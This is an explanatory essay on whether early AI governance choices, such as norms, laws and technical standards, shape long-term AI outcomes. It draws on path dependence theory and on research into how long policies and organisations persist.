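# Do early AI governance choices shape long-term AI outcomes?

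## The claim, the people who made it and the terms it uses

AI governance is the set of norms, laws, standards and organisations through which people make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2018 research on it was new, and much of what researchers studied was still taking shape. Companies and professional bodies were publishing codes of AI ethics, international standards bodies had just begun work on AI, and laboratories were starting to ask whether they should publish every system they built.

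Between 2018 and 2020, several researchers argued that early choices about AI governance would have lasting effects. They expected the norms, institutions, standards and research cultures of the day to carry over into the governance of far more powerful systems. If they were right, someone who cared mainly about very advanced AI had good reason to sit on a standards committee in 2019 rather than wait until the advanced systems were closer and easier to understand.

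### Near-term and long-term AI issues

The claim grew out of a dispute over priorities. By the late 2010s, the people who studied AI's effects on society had split loosely into two groups. One worked on near-term issues, which were problems with existing AI systems, such as data privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car crashes. The other worked on long-term issues, which were problems with much more advanced systems, up to machines that outperform people at nearly everything.

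Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two groups presentists and futurists and traced their dispute back to the beginnings of AI research. The early researchers I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level soon, and in 1965 Good warned of an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human minds far behind. Such machines did not appear, and most researchers turned to narrow systems that did one job. Many came to see talk of human-level AI as a risk to their reputation. In the 2010s, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) began to work very well, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led people to take the futurists seriously.

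In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that fear of superhuman machines distracted people from discrimination in the systems that already sorted and judged them. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another prominent AI researcher, cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied that superhuman AI could still deserve attention now even if it was more than 25 years away. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) pointed out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that Etzioni had answered an argument Bostrom never made, because Bostrom's case did not require superintelligence to be close.

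The dispute reflected a disagreement about which problems were worth a researcher's time. According to Baum, many futurists began from the principle that all lives count equally, including future ones. They reasoned that far more people may live in the future than live now, so even a small chance that AI changes the whole course of civilisation outweighs most present problems. Presentists preferred problems they could observe and test, and they found that politicians and the public did too. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that much of the division came from this tension between extreme effects and well-understood ones.

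"Long-term" also covered issues that might arise soon. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 10 per cent chance that AI would beat all humans at all tasks within a decade, and a 25 per cent chance within two. He warned readers not to rely on those figures, but on the experts' estimates, "long-term" issues could arrive while a regulation written in 2018 was still in force.

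The dispute was still active in 2025, when the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch published *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*. AlgorithmWatch accepted that long-term risks are serious but objected to the attention superintelligence receives while highly capable models already need urgent governance.

### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, though other definitions were in use. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four, all of which leave a good deal vague. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky had required a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Dafoe deliberately set a lower threshold, "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power", because he observed that the first steam engines would not have looked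 revolutionary to most people. Karnofsky, Dafoe and most others defined the term by AI's effects, so a system can count as transformative without having anything like a human mind. The political scientist Michael Horowitz defined it by capability instead, as AI that can do more than a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone added that transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even if it had the will, knowledge and resources. Their example is electricity, because many people would die if a society tried to give it up. If nobody can undo a transition, the rules in force while it happens matter more than better rules written later.

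A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, which they uphold through approval and blame rather than in court. For example, AI laboratories might expect one another to test a model for misuse before releasing it.

The economist North (1991), in *Institutions*, defines institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure political, economic and social life. They include formal rules, such as constitutions, laws and property rights, and informal ones, such as customs, taboos and codes of conduct. Norms and standards are therefore institutions, and Dafoe's research agenda also counts norms among them. In this usage, a ministry or a testing laboratory is an organisation that makes or applies institutions. The distinction matters when judging what has lasted, because people can go on following a rule after the organisation that taught it to them has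 closed, and an organisation can stay open for decades after everyone has stopped following its rule.

A formal standard is a document that people agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. It provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results", for common and repeated use. Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013) takes that wording from the guide that the main international standards bodies use. Engineers also use the word more loosely, for instance for a software library that most of an industry has settled on without a committee approving it.

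The Royal Society's *Research culture* defines research culture as the behaviours, values, expectations, attitudes and norms of research communities, which influence people's careers and how they conduct and communicate research. It includes, for example, whether an AI researcher expects colleagues to admire or resent a delay for safety testing.

Dafoe (2019) distinguishes two senses of "governance" in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*. The descriptive sense covers any processes people use to make and carry out decisions. The normative sense covers only good processes, usually meaning ones that are effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. An early choice can change governance in the descriptive sense for decades without improving it.

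### Who claimed what

Baum gave an early version of the claim, mainly about norms. He wanted AI researchers to make a habit of caring how their work affects society, and he thought it easiest to begin with problems such as discrimination, which researchers already accept as real. He wrote that "what is now long-term AI may one day become near-term AI." If the habit lasts until then, researchers who learned it while working on biased algorithms will apply it to advanced systems.

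This argument holds only if the norms last, and Baum supported that condition with a comparison. Norms against slavery, racism and sexism have proved durable, he wrote, so norms about the social effects of AI might be too. The comparison is weak because mass movements and legislation stand behind the norms he named, whereas a professional habit among AI researchers would have to last while employers pay them well to ship products. Baum's other argument concerned policy and assumes less about human nature. He argued that disputes about existing AI had already led legal scholars to learn the technical details, and would create government jobs for people who understand AI. Those people and their skills would then be available when harder problems came.

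In his research agenda on extreme risks from advanced AI, Dafoe asked what an ideal global system for governing such AI would look like. He wanted people to embed the system's principles and mechanisms early, "while the stakes are relatively low". He also thought that powerful governments and firms would cooperate more readily now if they could see a long-term plan compatible with their interests. His argument gives a reason to try this, but it leaves open whether a mechanism embedded in 2018 would still work once the stakes had risen.

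Later authors usually cite *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019), which calls it a mistake to see short-term and long-term issues as disconnected. The paper argues that long-term researchers should pay attention to the short term because the research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. It also argues that people who work on immediate problems could use the long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency work.

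Cihon (2019) repeated the point in a footnote in *Standards for AI Governance*, citing Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh. Cihon used it to argue that AI laboratories should help write international standards early, through existing bodies.

The fullest argument for urgency came from Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas in 2020. They described a closing window of opportunity. While a policy field is new, people can still choose how to frame its problems, which legal instruments to use and whom to work with. The field becomes harder to change as framings settle, the public forms impressions and interested parties learn what they stand to lose. Early choices can therefore create path dependence, in which early events change which outcomes are likely later, even after their original causes are gone. Stix and Maas feared that another group would use the window first. Talk of AI as an arms race between nations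 was already spreading, and they expected shifts in political mood that could make progress harder.

They proposed that the near-term and long-term camps agree on particular policies without agreeing on the reasons. For example, both might want limits on AI systems that manipulate what citizens see, the near-term camp because of present surveillance and the long-term camp because a future government might use such tools to make its own values permanent.

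Stix and Maas drew their evidence from other technologies. Biologists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to set shared safety standards for research on recombinant DNA, and observers still treat the meeting as a landmark. Scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public feud in 2003 left behind a caricature of the field. These cases support the idea that a united group of experts can influence policy. They provide much less evidence about how long the influence lasts. The United States, for example, left the missile treaty in 2002. Stix and Maas had little evidence about AI itself, and they admitted that it was too early to say clearly what effect the field's divisions were having.

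They also answered the objection that policy work done now may be useless because advanced AI could differ greatly from present systems or arrive in a very different political world. They doubted that many people held this view firmly. They replied that existing regulation will not always transfer to new problems, but it often provides the second-best tool, and having that tool available can be better than waiting for a slow process to produce the best one.

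These authors knew one another. Dafoe, Cihon and Prunkl all had posts or affiliations at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cihon thanked both Dafoe and Maas for comments, and Whittlestone, at Cambridge, wrote with Prunkl and with Gruetzemacher. Their agreement is better evidence that the view spread among colleagues than that several people reached it independently.

Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to the near-term/long-term labels because they conflate four separate things: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far ahead its effects lie (impacts), how well people understand those effects (certainty) and how large they are (extremity). Each is a matter of degree. Separating capabilities from impacts reveals questions that both camps had neglected about the long-term effects of existing AI systems, such as whether today's algorithms could entrench inequality in a way that later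 generations cannot reverse, and how applications that need large amounts of data will change privacy norms over several decades.

This is consistent with the claim but doesn't support it. Prunkl and Whittlestone posed their examples as questions and didn't explain how an early choice would constrain a later one. A technology can also have a lasting effect on society without having one on how people govern advanced AI. For example, cheap facial recognition might change what privacy means for fifty years without affecting who may train a dangerous system, or on what terms.

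### The claim as an argument

The authors say only that early decisions "can" have long-term implications or "could" affect outcomes. This is hard to deny but not very useful, because almost any decision could affect later ones. The stronger claim worth disputing is that early choices about AI governance change how well people will govern transformative AI, and that the effect is large and predictable enough to justify effort now. None of these authors spelled out the premises this claim requires. The four conditions below are a new reconstruction of those premises, and their names are also new.

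- Contingency: the choice could have gone otherwise.
- Persistence: the choice, or its effect, lasts until advanced AI arrives.
- Relevance: what lasts still bears on advanced AI.
- Direction: people can tell, when they choose, whether it will help or harm.

Contingency, persistence and relevance together are enough for early choices to shape later outcomes. Direction is a condition on what people know. Without it, early choices still shape outcomes, but nobody has a reason to prefer one choice to another. Persistence applies to the effects of a rule as well as to its text. For example, companies may keep the habits they formed under a law after parliament repeals it.

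A hypothetical case shows how much each condition matters. Suppose that in 2019 a country passes a law requiring companies to report serious failures of their AI systems to a small public office, and that transformative AI arrives in 2035. By then the office has sixteen years of records and staff who know what to ask, and companies are used to answering. When a new system behaves dangerously in testing, its developer reports it and other laboratories check their own systems for the same fault, so the 2019 law has made the world safer.

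Each condition can fail separately. Contingency fails if insurers were about to demand the same reports anyway, because the law then made no difference. Persistence fails if a new government closes the office in 2024, its staff scatter and companies stop keeping records, because nothing the law created then lasts until 2035. Relevance fails if the lawmakers wrote the duty for products on sale, but the failures that matter in 2035 happen inside laboratories before any sale. Even a well-run office would then miss them. Direction fails if nobody in 2019 could tell whether compulsory reporting would make companies more candid or teach them to stop looking for faults, because a person who wanted safe AI then had no reason to campaign for the law rather than against it.

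The argument needs all four conditions to hold, so modest doubts about each one add up. Someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give the argument about a 41 per cent chance.

Persistence and relevance are probably not independent, though, because wording that helps a rule persist can make it less relevant. Baum, drawing on the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, suggested that lawmakers phrase rules in general terms, such as a duty to choose the more beneficial AI design, so that the rules survive changes in technology. Such a rule might well persist, but Stix and Maas warned that agreement on broad principles often gives no guidance on what to do, and a duty general enough to apply to every possible system may not constrain any of them.

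The opposing view is that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is different enough from earlier AI to need its own institutions. If so, people will have to write the important rules specifically for those models, and the choices of 2018–2020 matter little.

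## How early choices come to bind later ones, and how often they do

Of the four conditions, persistence has the most research behind it. In the early 1980s economists began to develop a theory of path dependence, largely to explain why people keep using technical standards after the reasons for adopting them no longer apply. Political scientists later applied the theory to laws and organisations. Other researchers have measured how long political choices last, mostly in more recent work.

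### How small events can have lasting effects

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody has a preference, so at first some people drive on the left and some on the right. But each driver is better off on the side that most others use, so once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else moves over to it. Which side wins may depend on where the traffic lights went up, or on a dog that ran into the road. Afterwards no driver can gain by switching alone, and a small payment would probably not persuade anyone to switch.

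A choice has increasing returns when an option becomes more attractive to keep using as more people use it. Arthur showed that under increasing returns the winning option need not be the best one, and that even an observer who knew everyone's preferences could not predict the winner. Small accidents can decide the result, whereas under diminishing returns they tend to cancel out.

In Arthur's fuller model, two groups of people choose between two technologies, A and B. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a version with numbers. When neither technology has any users, one group gets a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other gets 8 from A and 10 from B. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its benefit by 1 for later adopters. People arrive in random order, and while the technologies have similar numbers of users, each person picks the one their own group prefers. But once A is more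 than 20 adoptions ahead, its popularity outweighs the second group's 2-point preference for B, and everyone who arrives after that chooses A. This is lock-in, a strong form of path dependence in which the range of likely long-run outcomes has narrowed sharply.

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Pierson (2000) used an urn to show why early events matter more than late ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between almost none and almost all.

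The chance of drawing red always equals the present share of red, so on average each draw leaves the share unchanged, and the expected final share equals the present one. It starts at 1/2. After the first draw the urn holds three balls, and the expected final share of red becomes 2/3 if the draw was red or 1/3 if it was black. The gap between those two results, 1/3, measures how much the first draw matters. For draw number *n* the gap is 1/(*n* + 2), so by the eleventh draw it is only 1/13. The first draw alone accounts for a third of the variance in the final share, and the first ten draws together account for five-sixths. Even after a red first draw, though, black ends up in the majority one time in four.

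The urn's starting contents matter as much as the order of the draws. If it begins with fifty balls of each colour, the gap for the first draw is only 1/101. An early choice therefore has a large effect only if little has built up before it. In 2018 this condition held for some questions but less so for others. Few rules were specific to AI, but data protection law, product liability law and the international standards bodies were already well established.

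The urn model also leaves out shocks. Suppose someone adds 100 red balls after ten draws, regardless of what the urn holds by then. The difference the first draw makes to the expected final share of red balls falls from 1/3 to 1/28. A war, a scandal or a sudden jump in a technology's capabilities might similarly reduce the influence of early rules.

The urn model also leaves out deliberate reform. Governments can order everyone to switch together, which no single driver on Arthur's island can do. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right overnight in 1967, and Pierson mentions Britain's change to metric units. He thinks such cases are easy to overrate, because the metric change was cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once.

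People who see lock-in coming can also try to steer it. In the 1970s JVC shared its VHS video format with several major competitors, while Sony launched its rival, Betamax, without major partners. Manufacturers and shops increasingly backed VHS because they expected it to win, and it did. When competitors understand what is at stake, early outcomes depend less on luck and more on money and strategy. A group with little money is then less likely to change an early choice, because better-funded groups may already be fighting over it.

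A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are unusually open and their effects unusually lasting. Pierson cites research on European party systems, in which major historical conflicts produced parties that kept themselves going for generations. He warns against confusing the juncture with path dependence, the process that makes its results last. Small events can also have lasting effects, so a lasting effect does not prove there was a dramatic turning point.

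When Stix and Maas described a closing window in 2020, they were in effect claiming that AI governance had reached a critical juncture. Showing that they were right would require evidence that the options were open and that some mechanism has since held the chosen ones in place. People living through a supposed juncture can't easily provide that evidence, because they don't know whether a bigger juncture is coming.

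Pierson uses "path dependence" only for processes with increasing returns. The wider sense of the term also covers early choices that matter because they provoke a reaction. For example, a clumsy AI law might turn a generation of politicians against regulation and so shape governance long after its repeal.

### What holds a choice in place

The economic historian Paul David, who developed the theory alongside Arthur, named three conditions for path dependence in technology: the parts of a system have to fit together, a technique becomes more valuable as more people use it, and investments are hard to reverse. Pierson argued that politics adds further obstacles to change. Together, their work gives five main reasons a choice may last.

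Sunk costs are the most familiar way that early choices bind later ones, though Pierson dislikes the term because money already spent should not affect a decision. An existing arrangement goes on producing benefits, while a replacement needs a large new outlay before it produces any. Spain's railways, for example, have a different gauge (the distance between the rails) from those of France. Puffert reports that the difference has become more costly as Spain's economy has become more integrated with the rest of the European Union, but an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion has deterred Spain from converting. A regulation can create similar costs if companies have built databases and hired staff to comply with it.

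Coordination can keep a standard in place for centuries. Cost alone can't explain this, because equipment wears out. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which the engineer George Stephenson took from the horse-drawn coal tramways where he had gained his experience. None of the early nineteenth-century track or rolling stock is still in service, but railways replace their equipment piece by piece, and each new piece has to fit the old ones. New lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers preferred another. The outcome could easily have been different, since Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had proposed 5 feet 6 inches.

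A third reason is learning. The United States developed the light-water nuclear reactor for submarines, then rushed it into civilian use to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology during the Cold War. As engineers gained experience with the design, it became the sensible choice for later reactors, although other designs might have turned out better with the same attention. Pierson thinks political ideas can last in a similar way, because people absorb information that fits their existing views and filter out much of the rest. For example, officials who first dealt with AI as a data protection problem may keep treating it as one.

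Vested interests can preserve an arrangement that costs everyone else a great deal. Until the mid-twentieth century, Britain's railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of them owned by collieries. The historian Scott, whose research Puffert summarises, estimated that modern wagons under railway control would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the law required the railways either to carry the old wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The wagons survived until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Pierson adds that people with political power can use it to rewrite the rules in their favour, so that a small early advantage grows.

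Finally, lawmakers often make their rules hard to repeal. Some EU decisions need unanimity, and an amendment to the US constitution needs several supermajorities. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson quotes, observed that politicians expect their opponents to take office eventually, so they sometimes design agencies that they themselves can't control. Short time horizons also make repeal harder, because the downsides of reform come at once and the benefits go to somebody else. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on the long-term finances of Social Security, which he reportedly called "some other guy's problem".

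### Why a lasting choice may be harmless

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accepted that history affects which options people use, but doubted that it often leaves people with a bad option they could have avoided.

Arthur had used a second set of numbers to argue that it could. In this version, A starts with a benefit of 10 and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts with 4 and gains 3. Anyone who considers only the present benefit chooses A. After ninety people have done so, A gives a benefit of 19, but B would have given 31 if they had all chosen it instead. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that people can look ahead. A company that owned B could sell it below cost at first, win the early users and raise the price later.

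Liebowitz and Margolis also sorted path dependence into three degrees. In the first, history determines which of several about equally good options people end up with. In the second, people regret the result, but they couldn't have foreseen it or would lose more by changing it than by living with it. People could feasibly have reached a better outcome only in the third. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that only this third degree counts as a market failure, and that nobody had demonstrated a real example of it.

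Much of the argument was about the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could find trained typists, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. David thought this had kept out the Dvorak keyboard, which he considered superior. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the evidence for Dvorak's dramatic superiority came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated about 10 per cent. Either way, retraining the world's typists would probably cost more than it saved. Puffert concludes that history did affect which keyboard became standard, but that the harm was much smaller than David's sources suggested.

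The coal wagons are a harder case for Liebowitz and Margolis, because the waste was large and a remedy followed quickly once the ownership rules changed. Puffert still hesitates to call them third-degree path dependence, since nobody has calculated whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the rules earlier.

Pierson argued that the objection has much less force in politics than in markets. Someone who designs a better constitution can't patent it or raise venture capital for it. Voters rarely get to compare rival institutions, and when a policy fails they often can't tell which part of it was at fault. This reply is convincing for laws but less so for companies' voluntary practices, because AI companies do compete, and a few large developers can agree on a new practice more easily than millions of typists can agree on a new keyboard layout.

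Early AI governance choices could shape long-term outcomes even if lock-in is not harmful, and proponents of this claim hoped that good rules would lock in. But a rule's survival does not by itself show that the early choice mattered. If companies still follow a 2019 standard in 2026, it may have lasted because it is good, because it is too unimportant to replace, or because any sensible group would have arrived at it anyway. To show that the early choice mattered, one has to show that a different choice was possible and would have led to a different outcome.

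### How rules change without repeal

Simply counting the rules that survive also leaves out changes within them. Political scientists distinguish several kinds of gradual change, which the imagined 2019 incident-reporting law from earlier can illustrate.

Layering means adding new rules or bodies while keeping the old ones. For example, the country might keep its law for products on sale and pass a second one for systems still inside laboratories. The early choice persists and may affect the new law through shared definitions or inspectors. But if the second law has nearly all the effect, the first law's survival is little evidence that the early choice shaped long-term outcomes.

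In conversion, people turn an existing rule or body to a new purpose. For example, the government might tell the reporting office to start testing advanced models itself. The office's legal powers and experienced staff would then matter a great deal, even though nobody in 2019 had planned for that use. Similarly, railways now run heavy freight and high-speed passenger trains on Stephenson's gauge, a track width that came from horse-drawn carts. Conversion can keep an early choice from becoming irrelevant, but it can also defeat the founders' aims, for instance if a later government uses a safety office mainly to promote its own AI industry.

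Displacement means replacing an existing rule or body with a new one, though some of the old one may survive. When states dissolved the International Refugee Organization in 1952, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees continued many of its activities. Judging how much of an early choice survived displacement requires checking whether the new body took over the old one's methods and people or started again.

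A rule can also lose its effect while its wording stays the same, which political scientists call drift. The reporting law would drift if the important failures started happening in laboratories instead.

### How long political choices last

The best evidence about laws comes from a 2023 paper by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, who traced more than 800 US state policies that voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. He found that passing a referendum makes the policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in effect 20, 40 or even 100 years later (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*).

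The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. A state where 50.5 per cent of voters approved a measure is probably much like one where 49.5 per cent did, so later differences between such states probably come from the result of the vote. Freitas-Groff used votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A century later, just under 80 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that narrowly failed.

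This comparison is more useful than a survival rate for judging early AI choices because it tests contingency and persistence together. If nearly all the losing policies had become law a few years later, the original votes would have made little lasting difference, however long the winning policies survived. The pattern held across a wide range of topics, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRiSS page about his dissertation. Freitas-Groff found similar persistence in congressional legislation and in referendums abroad, though with much smaller samples.

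Freitas-Groff's explanation differs from Arthur's and Pierson's. He found no evidence that policies create their own support or that voters change their minds once a policy is in place. On his account, a question attracts attention around the time of the vote, and afterwards few people care enough to raise it again. A policy can therefore last for decades even when there are no increasing returns.

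Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied what happens after a measure fails, using 1,640 referendums on land conservation that 1,031 US municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. Places where a measure narrowly failed held about 0.47 more referendums over the next five years than places where one narrowly passed, and they passed about 0.28 more. The researchers take this to mean that, after a narrow loss, nearly half of municipalities tried again and just over a quarter succeeded.

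By their own figures, most narrow defeats still stood five years later. On average, conservation funding in the places that first voted no never caught up with funding in the places that voted yes. They describe initial defeat as "often reversed", which is fair if one expects campaigners to give up after losing. Freitas-Groff also found that many defeated measures pass within the first few years or decades, after which the rate levels off. Together the two studies suggest that a narrow early defeat is easiest to reverse soon after it happens, while the measure's supporters are still organised.

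A policy can also remain law without having any effect. *The Effectiveness of Local Conservation Ballots* (Hogan, Frank and colleagues, 2025) tested whether approved conservation measures made a difference by comparing bird numbers around the same kind of vote threshold. The measures had modest but significant effects on bird abundance, and these effects built up over ten years.

Elections can also have lasting effects. In *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results*, Fowler and Hall (2015) studied close races for the US Congress and state legislatures. A district that one party narrowly won was more likely than not to have a representative from that party ten years later. In the US Senate and the lower chambers of state legislatures, this was still true after three decades. This mattered for policy because a narrowly elected Republican was about 40 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively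 than a narrowly elected Democrat.

Fowler and Hall trace most of the effect to individual politicians who keep winning re-election. The effect was smaller in states with term limits, and legislators did not move closer to their voters' views over time. The early choice lasted largely because a particular person stayed in the job, which suggests that how long some early AI choices last may also depend on particular people.

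Research on organisations gives less encouraging figures. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923, about 85 per cent, were still operating in 1973. David Lewis, another political scientist, later found that by 1997 the US government had ended 62 per cent of the agencies it had created since 1946. The results differ partly because Kaufman's sample included many organisations that had already survived their riskiest years, and his method missed any that appeared and vanished between 1923 and 1973. Lewis's sample is the closer comparison for AI offices that governments set up around 2018–2020.

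International organisations are also less durable than their reputation suggests. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, 218, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within twenty years of their founding. Nearly half of the 218 had a successor or became part of another body.

International organisations with worldwide membership had a much lower risk of death than regional ones, and technical and scientific bodies had a lower risk than economic ones. Death rates rose sharply around the two world wars, and *What Kills International Organizations?* likewise identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one member's departure may not affect an organisation's lifespan, although several departures raise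 the risk of death. When the leading power in a region leaves, its departure can even prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation.

Survival figures overstate how much endures because they include organisations that exist but do little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations since 1950 and found that only about 52 per cent were alive and functioning. Nearly 38 per cent were "zombies", which continued to exist without being truly active, and about 10 per cent were essentially dead.

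None of these survival rates measures whether the original choice made a difference. An organisation may last a century because states would have created something like it anyway. The referendum studies are better on this point, but they cover only close votes, so they can't show what happens when someone pushes through a policy that most people oppose, or passes one that nearly everybody already wanted.

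### How far the evidence applies to AI

Laws can last long enough to influence transformative AI. If it arrives in 2035, a law from 2018 needs to have an effect for 17 years, and Freitas-Groff found that referendum results still had large effects after 20. But two of his other findings suggest that AI laws will persist less than the average referendum result. Policies likely to attract more public interest after the vote persisted less, and interest in AI has risen enormously since 2018. Persistence also seemed weaker where lawmakers could bargain over the details. In Congress, for example, failed policies often passed later in a weaker form. AI laws contain many details to bargain over, such as which systems they cover and how large the fines are.

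The evidence on voluntary norms is less direct. Freitas-Groff guesses that company policies and cultural changes last less well than laws, but he has no comparable measurements and says he is very unsure. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of 58 large American voluntary associations. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept more than 1 per cent of the population as members (or half that for single-sex groups) for at least five decades. But Skocpol counted only associations that had reached that size at some point, so her figures can't show how many small ones failed early. An association's survival also doesn't prove that its members still follow its original norms.

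Pierson expects political arrangements to persist mainly because law is compulsory and people can't easily leave. But a company can usually drop a voluntary norm without anyone's permission. Whether the norm lasts then depends on whether a company gains or loses by being the only one to depart from it.

Breaking some norms hurts the company that does it. If every laboratory describes its models in the same format, a laboratory that invents its own makes life harder for its customers and itself. Such a norm, like the rule about which side of the road to use, may last for decades without enforcement. Companies may gain by breaking other norms. For example, a company that breaks a promise to delay a product for extra safety tests may win customers from rivals that keep it. Such norms need other support, such as law, pressure from staff or the threat of public blame. Neither Arthur's drivers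 nor Stephenson's railways faced this temptation, so their history gives little reason to expect that promises of this kind will last.

Lasting norms can also be bad. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) extends Arthur's idea to how people rely on AI, and argues that habits that suit each user could lock in and lower shared standards for checking AI output. This is a theoretical model rather than a measurement, but companies and users do form habits whether or not anyone is trying to shape them.

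Rapid AI progress can help an early choice persist, but it can also make the choice irrelevant before anyone repeals it. VHS, for example, beat Betamax completely, but hardly anyone uses either now. Changed conditions can also break a lock-in directly. Puffert describes farmers who had to use the same pest control method as their neighbours until new pests arrived or the old ones became resistant to pesticides.

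Stephenson's gauge, on the other hand, has survived almost every change in railway technology, because each new generation of trains had to run on the existing track. An early AI rule is more likely to last if later rules similarly have to fit it, for example because new laws reuse its definitions or inspectors already rely on its tests. If lawmakers can write rules for frontier AI without referring to older ones, as they might for a new kind of product, the early rule has no such advantage. All of this evidence comes from societies in which people made and changed the rules, whereas advanced AI could itself make some choices far harder to reverse.

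## Technical standards

Technical standards resemble Stephenson's railway gauge more than any other early AI choice does, but the likeness is mostly superficial. The gauge lasted because later equipment had to fit it. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, point out that different companies' AI systems rarely need to connect to one another, so there has been little demand for compatibility standards. Most AI standards are about managing risk, and a company can ignore them and still sell a working product. Their influence depends on whether customers, regulators or trade rules give companies a reason to comply.

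### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are countries, each represented by its national standards body and holding one vote. Once the members approve a proposal, the national bodies nominate experts to a working group, which writes the draft. The experts must reach consensus, though not unanimity, and small changes of wording often settle an objection. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), whose best-known standards include Wi-Fi, has a more open procedure, in which anyone interested can join most of its AI working groups by getting in touch.

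Roberts and Ziosi report that an ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months to develop. Committees then usually revise it every five years, though they can start sooner, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). If a committee spends three years writing a standard and doesn't revise it for five, companies may end up following advice that is eight years old.

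Technical standards are voluntary when first published. Cihon, whose 2019 paper makes the main case for working on AI standards early, described how this can change. Regulators can cite a standard in law. Governments can require it for purchases, as the US Department of Defense does with international software standards, and large companies can require it of their suppliers. A firm may also adopt a standard unprompted because it offers some protection in a lawsuit or lowers insurance premiums.

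Trade rules add some pressure to adopt international standards. World Trade Organization members are supposed to base their technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist, and a new international standard can expose an older national rule to challenge. But few such disputes have ended successfully, and a country can always leave a field unregulated. The commercial interests of multinationals may matter more. If a standard becomes compulsory in a large market, a multinational may follow it everywhere to keep its costs down, then lobby other governments to impose it on local competitors. For example, after the United States restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, the chemical company DuPont lobbied for a global ban.

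As with norms, companies follow some standards out of self-interest and others only under pressure. Phone makers adopt a common protocol willingly, but Cihon noted that a pollution standard needs somebody to reward compliance or punish noncompliance. Most AI safety standards also need such outside incentives.

Standards of this sort can still spread widely. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, although certifying a single facility can cost more than $100,000. Companies pay partly because a certificate improves their reputation with regulators. Cihon acknowledged that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems, and the number of certificates measures adoption rather than how much pollution the standard prevented.

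### Cihon's case for starting early

Cihon argued that existing standards bodies could spread safety practices among AI developers, and that "we do not necessarily need to design new institutions". These bodies already had procedures for settling technical disagreements, and the US and Chinese governments had declared international AI standards a priority. If governments later created a specialised AI agency, it could adopt existing standards, much as the treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO product standards.

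The argument for joining AI standards committees early drew on the history of mobile phones. After several generations of telecoms standards, companies and governments knew how much money was at stake, and by 2019 the United States and China were openly competing over the standards for 5G. AI standards were not yet so political, so people who joined the committees early could help set the ground rules before companies and governments settled into fixed positions.

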